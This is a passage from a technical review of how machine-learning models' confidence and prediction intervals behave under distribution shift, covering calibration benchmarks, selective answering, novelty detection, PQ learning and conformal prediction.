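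The researchers ran similar tests on other data. They rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits, and they added posts from newsgroups absent from the training data to the input of a program that sorts newsgroup posts. They also randomized a growing share of the category codes given to a program that predicts clicks on online advertisements.

The benchmark compared an ordinary softmax score with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and Bayesian methods applied to either all the weights or only the last layer. As the damage increased, accuracy fell, as expected, but calibration also got worse for every method. Ideally, confidence would have fallen by as much as accuracy, leaving the calibration error unchanged. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the damaged copies. A quarter of the copies had an error at or above the figure in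 the "upper quartile" columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles had similar median calibration errors, but they differed on the harder copies. There the ensemble's error was well under half that of the ordinary network, though its confidence and accuracy still differed by 11 percentage points, enough to mislead anyone who took the confidence figures literally. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so the benefit did not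 come simply from having more weights.

Ensembles did not perform best on every dataset. On the handwritten digits, a Bayesian treatment of all the weights did best, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.097, and temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's error to 0.113.

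They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from short stretches of DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the program had to choose one of the ten classes even for unfamiliar bacteria, but it could have given those answers lower confidence.

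### Why an old temperature stops working

An invented two-class example shows what happens to a fitted temperature when accuracy changes. On a typical clean picture, the network's score for its favoured class is 4 higher than its score for the other class. Softmax turns that lead into 98.2% confidence, but such answers are right only 92% of the time. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.64 shrinks the lead to 2.44 and lowers confidence to 92%.

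Blur then reduces the typical lead to 3 and the accuracy to 70%. With the old temperature, the network's confidence is 86%, which is 16 points too high. A temperature of 3.54 would correct this, but it would also lower the confidence on clean pictures to only 76%, so no single temperature suits both kinds of picture. To find the new temperature, the developer needs labelled blurred pictures, which are usually not available.

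In a 2026 study, Lehmann and colleagues tested temperature scaling on pretrained networks for satellite and aerial images. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images and then added simulated cloud. At the middle of five cloud levels, the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery had an average calibration error of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the error was 0.241 without scaling and 0.251 with it.

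Temperature scaling made one network's calibration worse. Swin-Tiny had the lowest calibration error of the 16 networks at that cloud level, 0.09, and scaling raised the error to about 0.16. This is probably because Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise its confidence on every image, including the cloudy ones.

### Wrong level and lost ranking

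Calibration and ranking are independent, so a large calibration error after a shift does not by itself mean that abstention has failed. Confidence may have become too high across the board while the ranking stayed intact, or the ranking itself may have become unreliable. Monitoring only how often the program abstains may not distinguish either problem from normal operation, or from the other.

Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases and answers those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Before the shift it makes 100 errors in all. Afterwards it makes 200, and the table shows two ways in which they might fall:

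| | Before the shift | Level wrong, ranking intact | Ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 700 | 850 | 650 |
| Errors among them | 14 | 68 | 130 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Cases withheld | 300 | 150 | 350 |
| Errors among them | 86 | 132 | 70 |

In the middle column, confidence has drifted upwards and the threshold lets too many cases through. But 132 of the 150 withheld answers are wrong, so low confidence is still a strong sign of error. If the 150 answers just above the threshold contain another 54 errors, the operator can raise the threshold to withhold those answers too. That leaves 700 answers with 14 errors, which brings the selective risk back to 2%.

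In the last column, the program is wrong on 20% of the cases it answers and 20% of those it withholds, so the threshold does no better than choosing cases at random. If the same is true at other thresholds, moving the threshold changes only how many cases the program answers. Coverage has dropped from 70% to 65%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal weekly variation, but the error rate among the answers has risen tenfold and silent failures have increased from 14 to 130.

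Confidence set at the wrong level can also produce a bad ranking when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. Suppose a program's answers to familiar questions are right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, but its answers to unfamiliar ones are right only 55% of the time when it is 85% confident. If it answers only when it is at least 83% confident, it withholds the better answers and gives the worse ones, even if its scores rank each kind of question well on its own. Such mixtures are probably the usual situation, because a system rarely stops receiving familiar cases when new kinds arrive.

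### Questions from another source

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured the effect of such a mixture. They trained BERT, a language model now long out of date, to find answers to questions in short passages from a collection called SQuAD. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included news articles and trivia. They asked how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

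With BERT's own highest probability as the confidence score, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 74.9%. The system fell short mainly because BERT was more overconfident on questions from the other collections, so it abstained on them too rarely compared with the familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used only seven facts about each case: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. The results depended on which examples they trained it on:

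| How the system decides what to answer | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT itself also trained on unfamiliar questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on familiar questions | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on familiar and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
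| Perfect ranking of the original BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The unfamiliar questions used in training came from a different collection from those in the test, but they still helped, presumably because the second model could learn from them what BERT's probabilities look like on unfamiliar questions. A few thousand such questions were more useful for training a second model to spot errors than for training BERT to answer them.

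The figures somewhat overstate how well every method would do in practice, because finding how many questions a system can answer at 80% accuracy requires knowing which test answers are right. A developer who chose the threshold from familiar questions alone would set it too low for the mixture and get less than 80% accuracy. The methods also still fall far short of a perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy, where the best one in the table answers fewer than half as many questions as a perfect ranking would allow.

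### Satellite images under cloud and noise

A recent study by Lehmann and colleagues tests both kinds of damage in 16 networks that classify satellite images. It uses four sets of images and three kinds of corruption: cloud with its shadows, sensor noise, and blur from the satellite's motion. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images. It fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. At the middle level of the other two corruptions, it was 15% with sensor noise and 66% with motion blur.

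Almost every network became overconfident, and more so as the damage to the images increased. For networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, the average calibration error rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.56 under the heaviest cloud. Ensembles helped only partly. Each consisted of five separately trained last layers on the same frozen network, so its members had less room to disagree than the ten complete networks in the 2019 benchmark. For one network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the calibration error slightly at the middle cloud level and raised it slightly at the highest.

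Choosing the network that was best calibrated on clean images would not have avoided the problem. Lehmann and colleagues compared the rankings of the 16 networks before and after the shift using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For calibration error, the correlation between clean images and the middle cloud level was 0.07.

To test abstention, they withheld the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The improvement shrank towards zero as the corruption got worse. For four of the 16 networks, withholding these answers slightly reduced accuracy under cloud or noise. They conclude that a system cannot use abstention to avoid errors it is confident about.

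However, the shrinking improvement overstates how much worse confidence has become at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Even a perfect selector that withheld a tenth of the answers would raise accuracy by 9.3 points from a starting accuracy of 84%, but by only 1.7 points from 15%, because so few of the answers are right.

A better guide is the other measure in the study, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the difference between a system's area and that of a perfect ranking. It also depends on accuracy, but one can compare it with the value that random scores would give, which is −a × ln(a):

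| Cloud | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain from withholding 10% | Excess area measured | Excess area with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | about 0.15 |
| Middle level | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | about 0.37 |
| Highest level | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | about 0.28 |

The measured excess is about a quarter of the random value on clean images, half at the middle cloud level and 70% at the highest. These rough figures, which treat the 16 networks as one, suggest that cloud made the ranking much worse but still better than random on average. An operator who could accept only a few errors would have to withhold two thirds of the images at the middle level even with a perfect ranking, and the real ranking was far from perfect.

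The most troublesome errors are those made with confidence above any reasonable threshold. For about one test image in ten, averaged over the three corruptions, the network's internal representation had moved more than usual and the network gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence. The share was 14% for the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

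All of the corruption was simulated, and the heaviest levels are severe. A human analyst would also do badly under complete cloud cover, so low accuracy there is not a fault in the network, though the analyst would presumably say that she could not see the ground. Only a simple last layer was trained for each task while the rest of the network stayed frozen, and the study does not establish whether retraining the whole network would make its confidence more reliable.

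### Video with most of the frames removed

Evidence can be missing from an input as well as damaged by cloud or noise. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested the effect of missing evidence by removing frames from short video clips. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since superseded, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about what happened in the clips and gave a confidence level with each answer. It received up to 18 frames of each clip in the main condition and 6 in the other.

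The model's average confidence dropped only from 83.2% to 80.4% when two thirds of the frames were gone, and its median confidence stayed at 90%. Ortiz also calculated a confidence score from the probabilities the model gave to the five answer letters. That score rose slightly, from 87.0% to 87.6%. He concludes that the model's confidence does not depend on how much evidence it has, and that a threshold tuned on full clips is unsafe on sparse ones.

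The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because confidence should follow the chance of being right, and that chance need not fall by two thirds when two thirds of the frames are missing. Six frames are often enough to see that a child is holding a ball. The error rate on the questions the model answered rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, a drop in accuracy of about four points, and stated confidence fell by about three.

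Nor did abstention fail at the threshold that Ortiz chose:

| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all answers | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at the same threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

With fewer frames, the system answered fewer questions but was as reliable as before on those it answered, which is roughly what an operator would want. Ortiz's main example is consistent with this. When asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, the model answered correctly from 18 frames with full confidence and wrongly from 6 frames with a confidence of 0.70. That is high for a wrong answer, but it is just below the threshold, so the system would have withheld the answer.

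The averages may hide a problem. For questions about what is visible in the scene, coverage stayed at 81% when the frames were removed, but accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. This is the silent pattern from the invented example on a small scale, with 11 errors in 81 answers instead of 6. By contrast, the model became much more selective about questions on the order of events and more accurate on the ones it answered.

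Ortiz found stronger evidence when he showed the model only the first or second half of a clip, which removes whole events that a question may be about. When he used the letter probabilities as the confidence score, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% with the first half and 78.7% with the second, but average confidence stayed within a point of its original 87%. The model's overconfidence therefore grew from about 5 points to almost 9. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from one model and 300 questions.

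### Engineering predictions outside the tested range

When a program predicts a quantity instead of a category, the usual way to express uncertainty is an interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and a wider interval means a less certain prediction. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing such intervals on seven engineering problems, including predicting the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant.

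They tested each method in three conditions. In the easiest, the new cases came from the same range as the training data. In the next, the two overlapped but the new cases leaned towards one end, such as hotter days. In the hardest, the new cases lay in a regime the method had hardly seen or not seen at all: concrete older than any specimen in the training data, a ship faster than any in the training tests, or an engine with a new kind of fault. Developers tuned nothing on the new cases, just as they could not before a real deployment. For four of the methods, the share of true values inside the 95% intervals was as follows:

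| Method | Same range | Partial overlap | New regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Quantile forest, based on decision trees | 93% | 92% | 55% |
| Constant-width interval set on held-out errors | 96% | 89% | 48% |

In the middle condition, the averages look tolerable but obscure the most important cases. In the worst subgroup of each problem, often the one furthest from the training data, the deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time.

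Lawal and colleagues also checked whether wider intervals went with larger errors. This distinguishes intervals that are the wrong size overall from intervals that no longer show which predictions are worse. They used a rank correlation that would be 1 if the widest intervals always belonged to the worst predictions. In the new regimes, the deep ensemble had a median of 0.65. Its networks tended to disagree more where they were more wrong, but not enough for the intervals to cover the errors. For example, if the errors on two predictions are 10 and 30 and the intervals extend only 4 and 12 on either side, making both intervals 2.5 times as wide would cover the errors. An engineer would need some measurements from the new regime to find the right factor, and the study did not test whether a factor learned from the old data would work.

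For the quantile methods based on decision trees, the correlation was about 0.22, and for intervals of constant width it was around zero. Rescaling can't fix either, since it would widen the intervals around good predictions as much as those around bad ones. The correlation is low for the tree-based methods because a decision tree divides the training range into segments and gives one answer for each, so everything beyond the last boundary gets the last segment's answer.

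In a test on heating buildings, for example, the methods learned from designs with a glazing measure of at most 25% and then predicted the heating load at 40%. The true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, and kept the same interval around it. Their intervals contained the true value in 2% to 4% of cases. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5.

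The Gaussian process reached its better figure of 70% because its intervals widen with distance from the training data, but they can become too wide to be useful. On a ship-engine problem, its intervals under the standard settings contained every true value because they were twice as wide as the whole range of possible results. Tuning the settings on the old data narrowed the intervals and reduced the share of true values they contained to 80%. On the heating problem, the same kind of tuning raised that share from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods, how much tuning helped on old data had almost no relation to how much it helped in a new regime.

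Only one of the 12 methods could decline to answer, and it withheld 98% of its predictions on the five problems that required extrapolation. The discussion of detecting unfamiliar inputs covers the conditions under which such methods can guarantee anything.

Developers can also create a hidden shift by how they divide their own data. Lawal and colleagues set the width of the intervals for the jet-engine problem in two ways. When they used held-out engines, constant-width intervals contained the true value for 96% of readings from new engines. When they used held-out readings from engines the model had already trained on, the figure dropped to 90%, and the intervals were narrower and so looked more precise. A model predicts a familiar engine better than a new one, so checking it on familiar engines underestimates its errors on new ones.

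### A street sensor in its first winter

One of the seven problems uses field measurements from a cheap sensor beside a city road in Italy. From March 2004 to April 2005, the sensor stood next to a certified instrument that recorded the true level of carbon monoxide. Because cheap sensors measure the gas only indirectly, a model has to learn how the sensor's electrical responses, together with temperature and humidity, correspond to the certified readings. Lawal and colleagues trained their models on the hours before 1 December and tested them on the winter that followed.

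On held-out hours from the earlier months, the four methods they followed month by month had 93% to 97% of the true readings inside their 95% intervals, which would satisfy most buyers. From December to March the results were different:

| Method | Readings inside the 95% interval, December to March |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 69% to 74% |
| Deep ensemble | 77% to 84% |
| Tree-based intervals, widened using held-out errors | 86% to 93% |

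Between a quarter and a third of the true readings fell outside the Gaussian process's 95% intervals, which should miss only one in twenty. Coverage dropped when the season changed and stayed low, so the autumn data contained no gradual decline that could have served as a warning.

The change was also hard to detect from the inputs. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the range of the earlier months, but winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its electrical response related to the quantity being measured. A Gaussian process widens its intervals as inputs move away from the training data, and these inputs stayed close to it. That may be why the Gaussian process did worst here after doing best on the problems that required extrapolation.

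This evidence is weaker than a record of a commercial product in use, because the study analyzed archived measurements and nobody was relying on the models at the time. It does show that a model can do well on old data and still give unreliable intervals in ordinary weather a few weeks later. Lawal and colleagues could see the errors because the certified instrument was still next to the sensor. They recommend comparing predictions with a few fresh measurements after deployment, since rising errors are an early sign that the intervals can no longer be trusted.

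## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what can be guaranteed

Most systems in use don't run alongside a certified instrument that can show when they are wrong, so developers often add a novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds its answer. Researchers usually call this out-of-distribution detection.

### What a novelty detector measures

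The detector that takes the least computation is the classifier's own confidence. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed treating a low top softmax probability as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still counts this baseline among the most competitive methods, although a network can be very confident on inputs far from its training data.

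Other detectors compare features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Developers run the training pictures through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class c, along with their spread Σ around that average. For a new picture with features e(x), the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

distance² = minimum over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

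Dividing by the spread makes a difference count for more where the training pictures vary little. Suppose gulls have a standard deviation of 10 on one feature and 1 on another, and the two features are unrelated. A picture that differs from the average gull by 5 on only the first feature has a squared distance of (5 ÷ 10)² = 0.25, while one that differs by 5 on only the second has a squared distance of (5 ÷ 1)² = 25. A simpler variant measures the distance to the nearest few training pictures, so it needs no assumption about the shape of each class.

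A generative model does not need classes. It learns a probability density p(x) over whole pictures, and the detector flags any picture with a low density, or likelihood. This seems like the most principled score, since an unfamiliar picture should be improbable under a good model of the familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar pictures with high likelihoods

Generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found this in models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. For one simplified version of a model called Glow, the paper's analysis shows that this would happen whatever parameter values training produced. The models seemed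 to capture low-level pixel statistics instead of what the pictures showed.

Part of the explanation is that a density can be highest where almost no samples fall. If a picture has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1, the most likely single picture is plain grey. But in nearly every sample the squared pixel values add up to about 1,000, which makes the picture's density about e⁵⁰⁰ times lower than that of plain grey. A detector that flags low likelihoods would accept the plain grey picture as the most familiar one possible. House numbers are smoother than most photographs of animals, which may raise their likelihood in a similar way.

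Li and colleagues add that a likelihood alone is not enough to detect foreign inputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is foreign depends on p(x | foreign) ÷ p(x), and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives 2 and −2 the same likelihood, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC, the chance that a random foreign input gets a lower likelihood than a random familiar one, is 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, reaches 0.921 because its likelihood keeps falling as inputs get larger.

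Nalisnick and colleagues note that generative models can detect unfamiliar inputs with other scores or changes to their training. Newer models do not automatically solve the problem, since Li and colleagues found that a diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, could fail badly when its training loss was used as the score.

### Whether an input is foreign and whether the answer is wrong

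Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of detectors built on classifiers. A novelty detector is supposed to detect inputs from a different distribution, but confidence measures only how sure the network is about which of its labels to choose, and feature distance measures only how unusual the features are. They argue that a better formula cannot fix this, because training a network to separate its own classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

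In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs, so the network represented the dogs much as it did cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Confidence did not reliably separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Networks were unsure about familiar photographs that contained several objects, and confidence distinguished these from photographs of unseen categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which they had never seen, as about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

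Preventing silent failures depends on predicting whether the answer will be wrong, which is a different question from whether the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they used its confidence to detect sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI, they missed more than 95% of them. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly, and the missed detections need not be silent failures. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for novelty detection generally fell short at predicting a model's own errors.

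Supporters of novelty detection can accept much of this. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats novelty detection and error prediction as complementary, and evaluates classifiers on both together. A program that sorts apes from bears would then have one signal for an ape it might mislabel and another for a meerkat, which belongs to neither class. This division is sensible, but it still needs a reliable signal for the meerkat, and Li and colleagues doubt that a classifier can supply one.

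Researchers have tested several ways to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure trains the network to assign equal probability to every label when shown pictures unrelated to its task. This improved the detection of most unseen categories, but accuracy on altered pictures of familiar categories fell by more than 10%. Another approach adds a class for "something else". A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform the alternatives, but depend on complete and accurately labelled data.

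Bayesian methods can grow more confident about unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar data increases, as in the earlier example with a single input. When Li and colleagues tested this with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Larger networks with more pretraining helped. With features from DINOv2, one of the largest, any detector would still have an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of unseen categories. This limit is modest, which suggests that the objection has less force for large models than for a network that knows three categories. The available detectors did much worse than this limit allows. Choosing the most informative features would have closed much of the gap, but the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

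*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check that relates more directly to whether a prediction is wrong. Researchers first identify the internal features that an aircraft's landing system relies on for its predictions. If those features are absent for a new camera image, the system discards its prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch cases where the network fails to find the runway in an ordinary-looking image, but it depends on researchers having identified the right features.

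### Near and far novelty

Detectors' performance depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, separates near novelty, where the categories are new but the pictures have a similar style, from far novelty, where the style is also obviously different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and adds a setting that tests whether a system can cope with altered pictures of familiar categories, which discourages detectors that flag every change.

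Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect, and it is easy to measure detection of them badly. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how the network's internal representation changes. On scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar category, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than chance. A mistake in the benchmark caused the low score. The network and the detector had both been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911.

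The table shows averages over five training runs. The last column gives results for a simple classifier that, unlike the detectors, had access to labelled foreign examples.

| Foreign category | Switching-off detector | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier with labelled foreign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, wrongly left in training | 0.326 | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| Memos, removed from training | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.985 |
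| Résumés, removed | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.992 |
| Forms, removed | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.967 |
| Scientific papers, removed | 0.818 | 0.862 | 0.959 |

In a similar test on newsgroup posts, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 when the missing category was Macintosh hardware, while the classifier with labelled examples reached 0.882. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign datasets for signs of the same mistake. The check flagged only one, a near pair with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. The best detector scored below 0.65 on this pair, though the pair is thought to be difficult rather than contaminated.

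These results come from one independent researcher, but correcting the benchmark had a large effect on results for both documents and newsgroup posts. They also show that a detector with good average performance may still miss a particular gap. The same kind of detector can be useful for a missing category of document and nearly useless for a missing newsgroup, and developers cannot test it on a category they have not thought of.

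### Two worlds with the same training data

Better detectors might improve these figures, but some errors would remain with any method that learns only from old data. Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs of adult gulls and terns, and then receives photographs of chicks that look like neither. The chicks could be gulls or terns. Because the training data contain only adults, they would be the same in either case, and so would the classifier.

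If it answers "gull", it is wrong about every chick in the second world, and if it answers "tern", it is wrong about every chick in the first. If it chooses at random, it is wrong half the time in both. Whatever method it uses, its error rates on the chicks it gives an answer for add up to 100% across the two worlds, so in at least one world it is wrong about half or more of them. More photographs of adults do not help, nor do unlabelled photographs of chicks, because both are the same in the two worlds.

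*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about machines that learn by copying an expert. If the situations in a new environment never occur in the old one, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one cannot determine what the expert would do in the new one. A guarantee therefore requires either abstaining or making an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, such as "chicks have the same beak shape as their parents".

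### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

One such assumption is that the correct rule belongs to a known class of rules. Suppose a blood measurement is healthy between two unknown limits and unhealthy outside them. The training data contain healthy patients at 4 and 6 and unhealthy ones at 2 and 9. Every interval that fits these patients includes all values from 4 to 6 and excludes all values of 2 or below and 9 or above. Values between 2 and 4, or between 6 and 9, fall inside some of these intervals and outside others.

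A system can answer where all the consistent rules agree and abstain in the disagreement region. If the true rule is an interval, the system then makes no errors, however unusual the new patients are. It answers "unhealthy" at a value of 30, which a distance-based detector would probably flag, and abstains at 3, which is in the middle of the familiar range.

However, the disagreement region can cover almost every input. If all the training patients were unhealthy, any value not yet seen could lie inside a narrow healthy interval, so the system would have to abstain on every new value. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the demand for zero errors and few refusals to work by Rivest and Sloan in 1988. Two years later, Kivinen showed that learning just rectangles under this demand can require an exponential number of examples, even when the new cases come from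 the same distribution as the old ones. A neural network can represent so many different rules that, for nearly any new picture, some pair of them would disagree.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues get more coverage by allowing a few errors and looking at the new inputs before deciding where to abstain. They call the setting PQ learning, after the distributions P of the old cases and Q of the new ones. The learner receives n labelled cases from P, n unlabelled cases from Q, and a class of rules that contains the true one. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it.

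The unlabelled cases help even with the blood test that has no healthy patients in its training data. The learner can abstain in any gap between the old values that contains more than, say, ten new patients, and answer "unhealthy" everywhere else. The healthy interval must lie within a single gap. If that gap contains more than ten new patients, the learner abstains on all of them. Otherwise it makes at most ten errors.

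Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to other classes of rules:

1. Train a classifier h that labels all the old cases correctly.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every old case but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new cases as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the new cases, refuse every input on which they differ and repeat the search.
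4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all the inputs that remain.

The true rule is one of the candidates in the search, because it also agrees with h on every old case. When the search stops, the true rule can therefore differ from h on at most a share ε of the new cases, which limits the errors among them. Rejectron refuses more than ε of the new cases in each round, so with ε = 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds. It never refuses an old case it has seen, so it seldom refuses a future case of the same kind.

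The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because no interval can include two points and exclude one between them. Define

ε* = √(8d × ln(2n) ÷ n) + 8 × ln(16 ÷ δ) ÷ n

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron makes errors on at most 2ε* of new cases and refuses at most ε* of old ones. For intervals and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows:

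| Labelled old cases, and the same number of unlabelled new ones | Limit on errors, new cases | Limit on refusals, old cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 1.5% |

These are worst-case limits, and Rejectron may do much better in practice. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of errors and refusals cannot shrink faster than √(d ÷ n). Halving that sum therefore takes about four times as many cases, compared with about twice as many when there is no shift.

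The guarantee limits refusals on old cases because no useful limit is possible for new ones. If the new cases have nothing in common with the old ones, refusing them all may be correct. The refusal rate on new cases is at most the rate on old cases plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is 0.3 and the system refuses 2% of old cases, it refuses at most 32% of new ones.

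Each round of Rejectron trains one more classifier, on data in which every old case counts n + 1 times as much as a new one. The proof assumes a routine that always finds the rule with the fewest errors. Finding that rule is easy for intervals, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it for a neural network. A variant, URejectron, doesn't use the labels and searches for pairs of rules that agree on the old inputs and disagree on the new ones. Developers can combine it with any classifier, but its search is harder and it may refuse inputs unnecessarily. In a small test on handwriting, a simple version trained on lower-case letters refused mostly capitals when given a mixture of both.

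PQ learning also assumes that the correct answer to a given input never changes. The ageing street sensor broke this assumption, because the same electrical response came to correspond to a different level of gas. If the best rule in the class is wrong in a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below √η, so when the best rule is wrong in 1% of cases, the combined rate may be around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using PQ learning to make up for training data that leave out groups of people. If a face classifier has seen few dark-skinned faces, they would rather collect more data, or not use machine learning, than refuse those people more often.

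### Conformal prediction and exchangeable cases

Conformal prediction works with any model and doesn't require a known class of rules, but it requires a stronger assumption about the data. A developer runs the finished model on, say, 99 held-out cases and sorts its errors by size. For a 95% interval, she takes the 95th smallest error and extends every new prediction by that amount in both directions.

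If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 95. This argument does not depend on the model, so it holds even for a bad one, although a bad model gets wide intervals. For a classifier, the same procedure produces a set of labels, such as "gull or tern".

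A natural way to abstain is to answer only when the set contains a single label. The error rate among those answers can still be high. Suppose a 95% guarantee leaves 50 misses in 1,000 cases, and only 200 of those cases have a single-label set. If all 50 misses are among those 200, the system is wrong on a quarter of the cases it answers.

The guarantee also stops holding when the data shift, which is why the constant-width intervals in Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests did so badly in new regimes.

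If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the developer knows how it changed, she can correct for this by reweighting the held-out errors. Suppose a model predicts a power plant's output, and 80 of its 100 held-out days are cool and 20 are hot. Errors on cool days are all below 2 megawatts. Of the hot days, 10 have errors below 3 megawatts and 16 have errors below 5. An interval extending 3 megawatts either side of the prediction therefore covers 90 of the 100 days. If half the days next summer are hot, the same interval will cover only about 75% of them. Reweighting the held-out errors so that hot and cool days count equally shows that an interval of 5 megawatts either side would cover about 90%.

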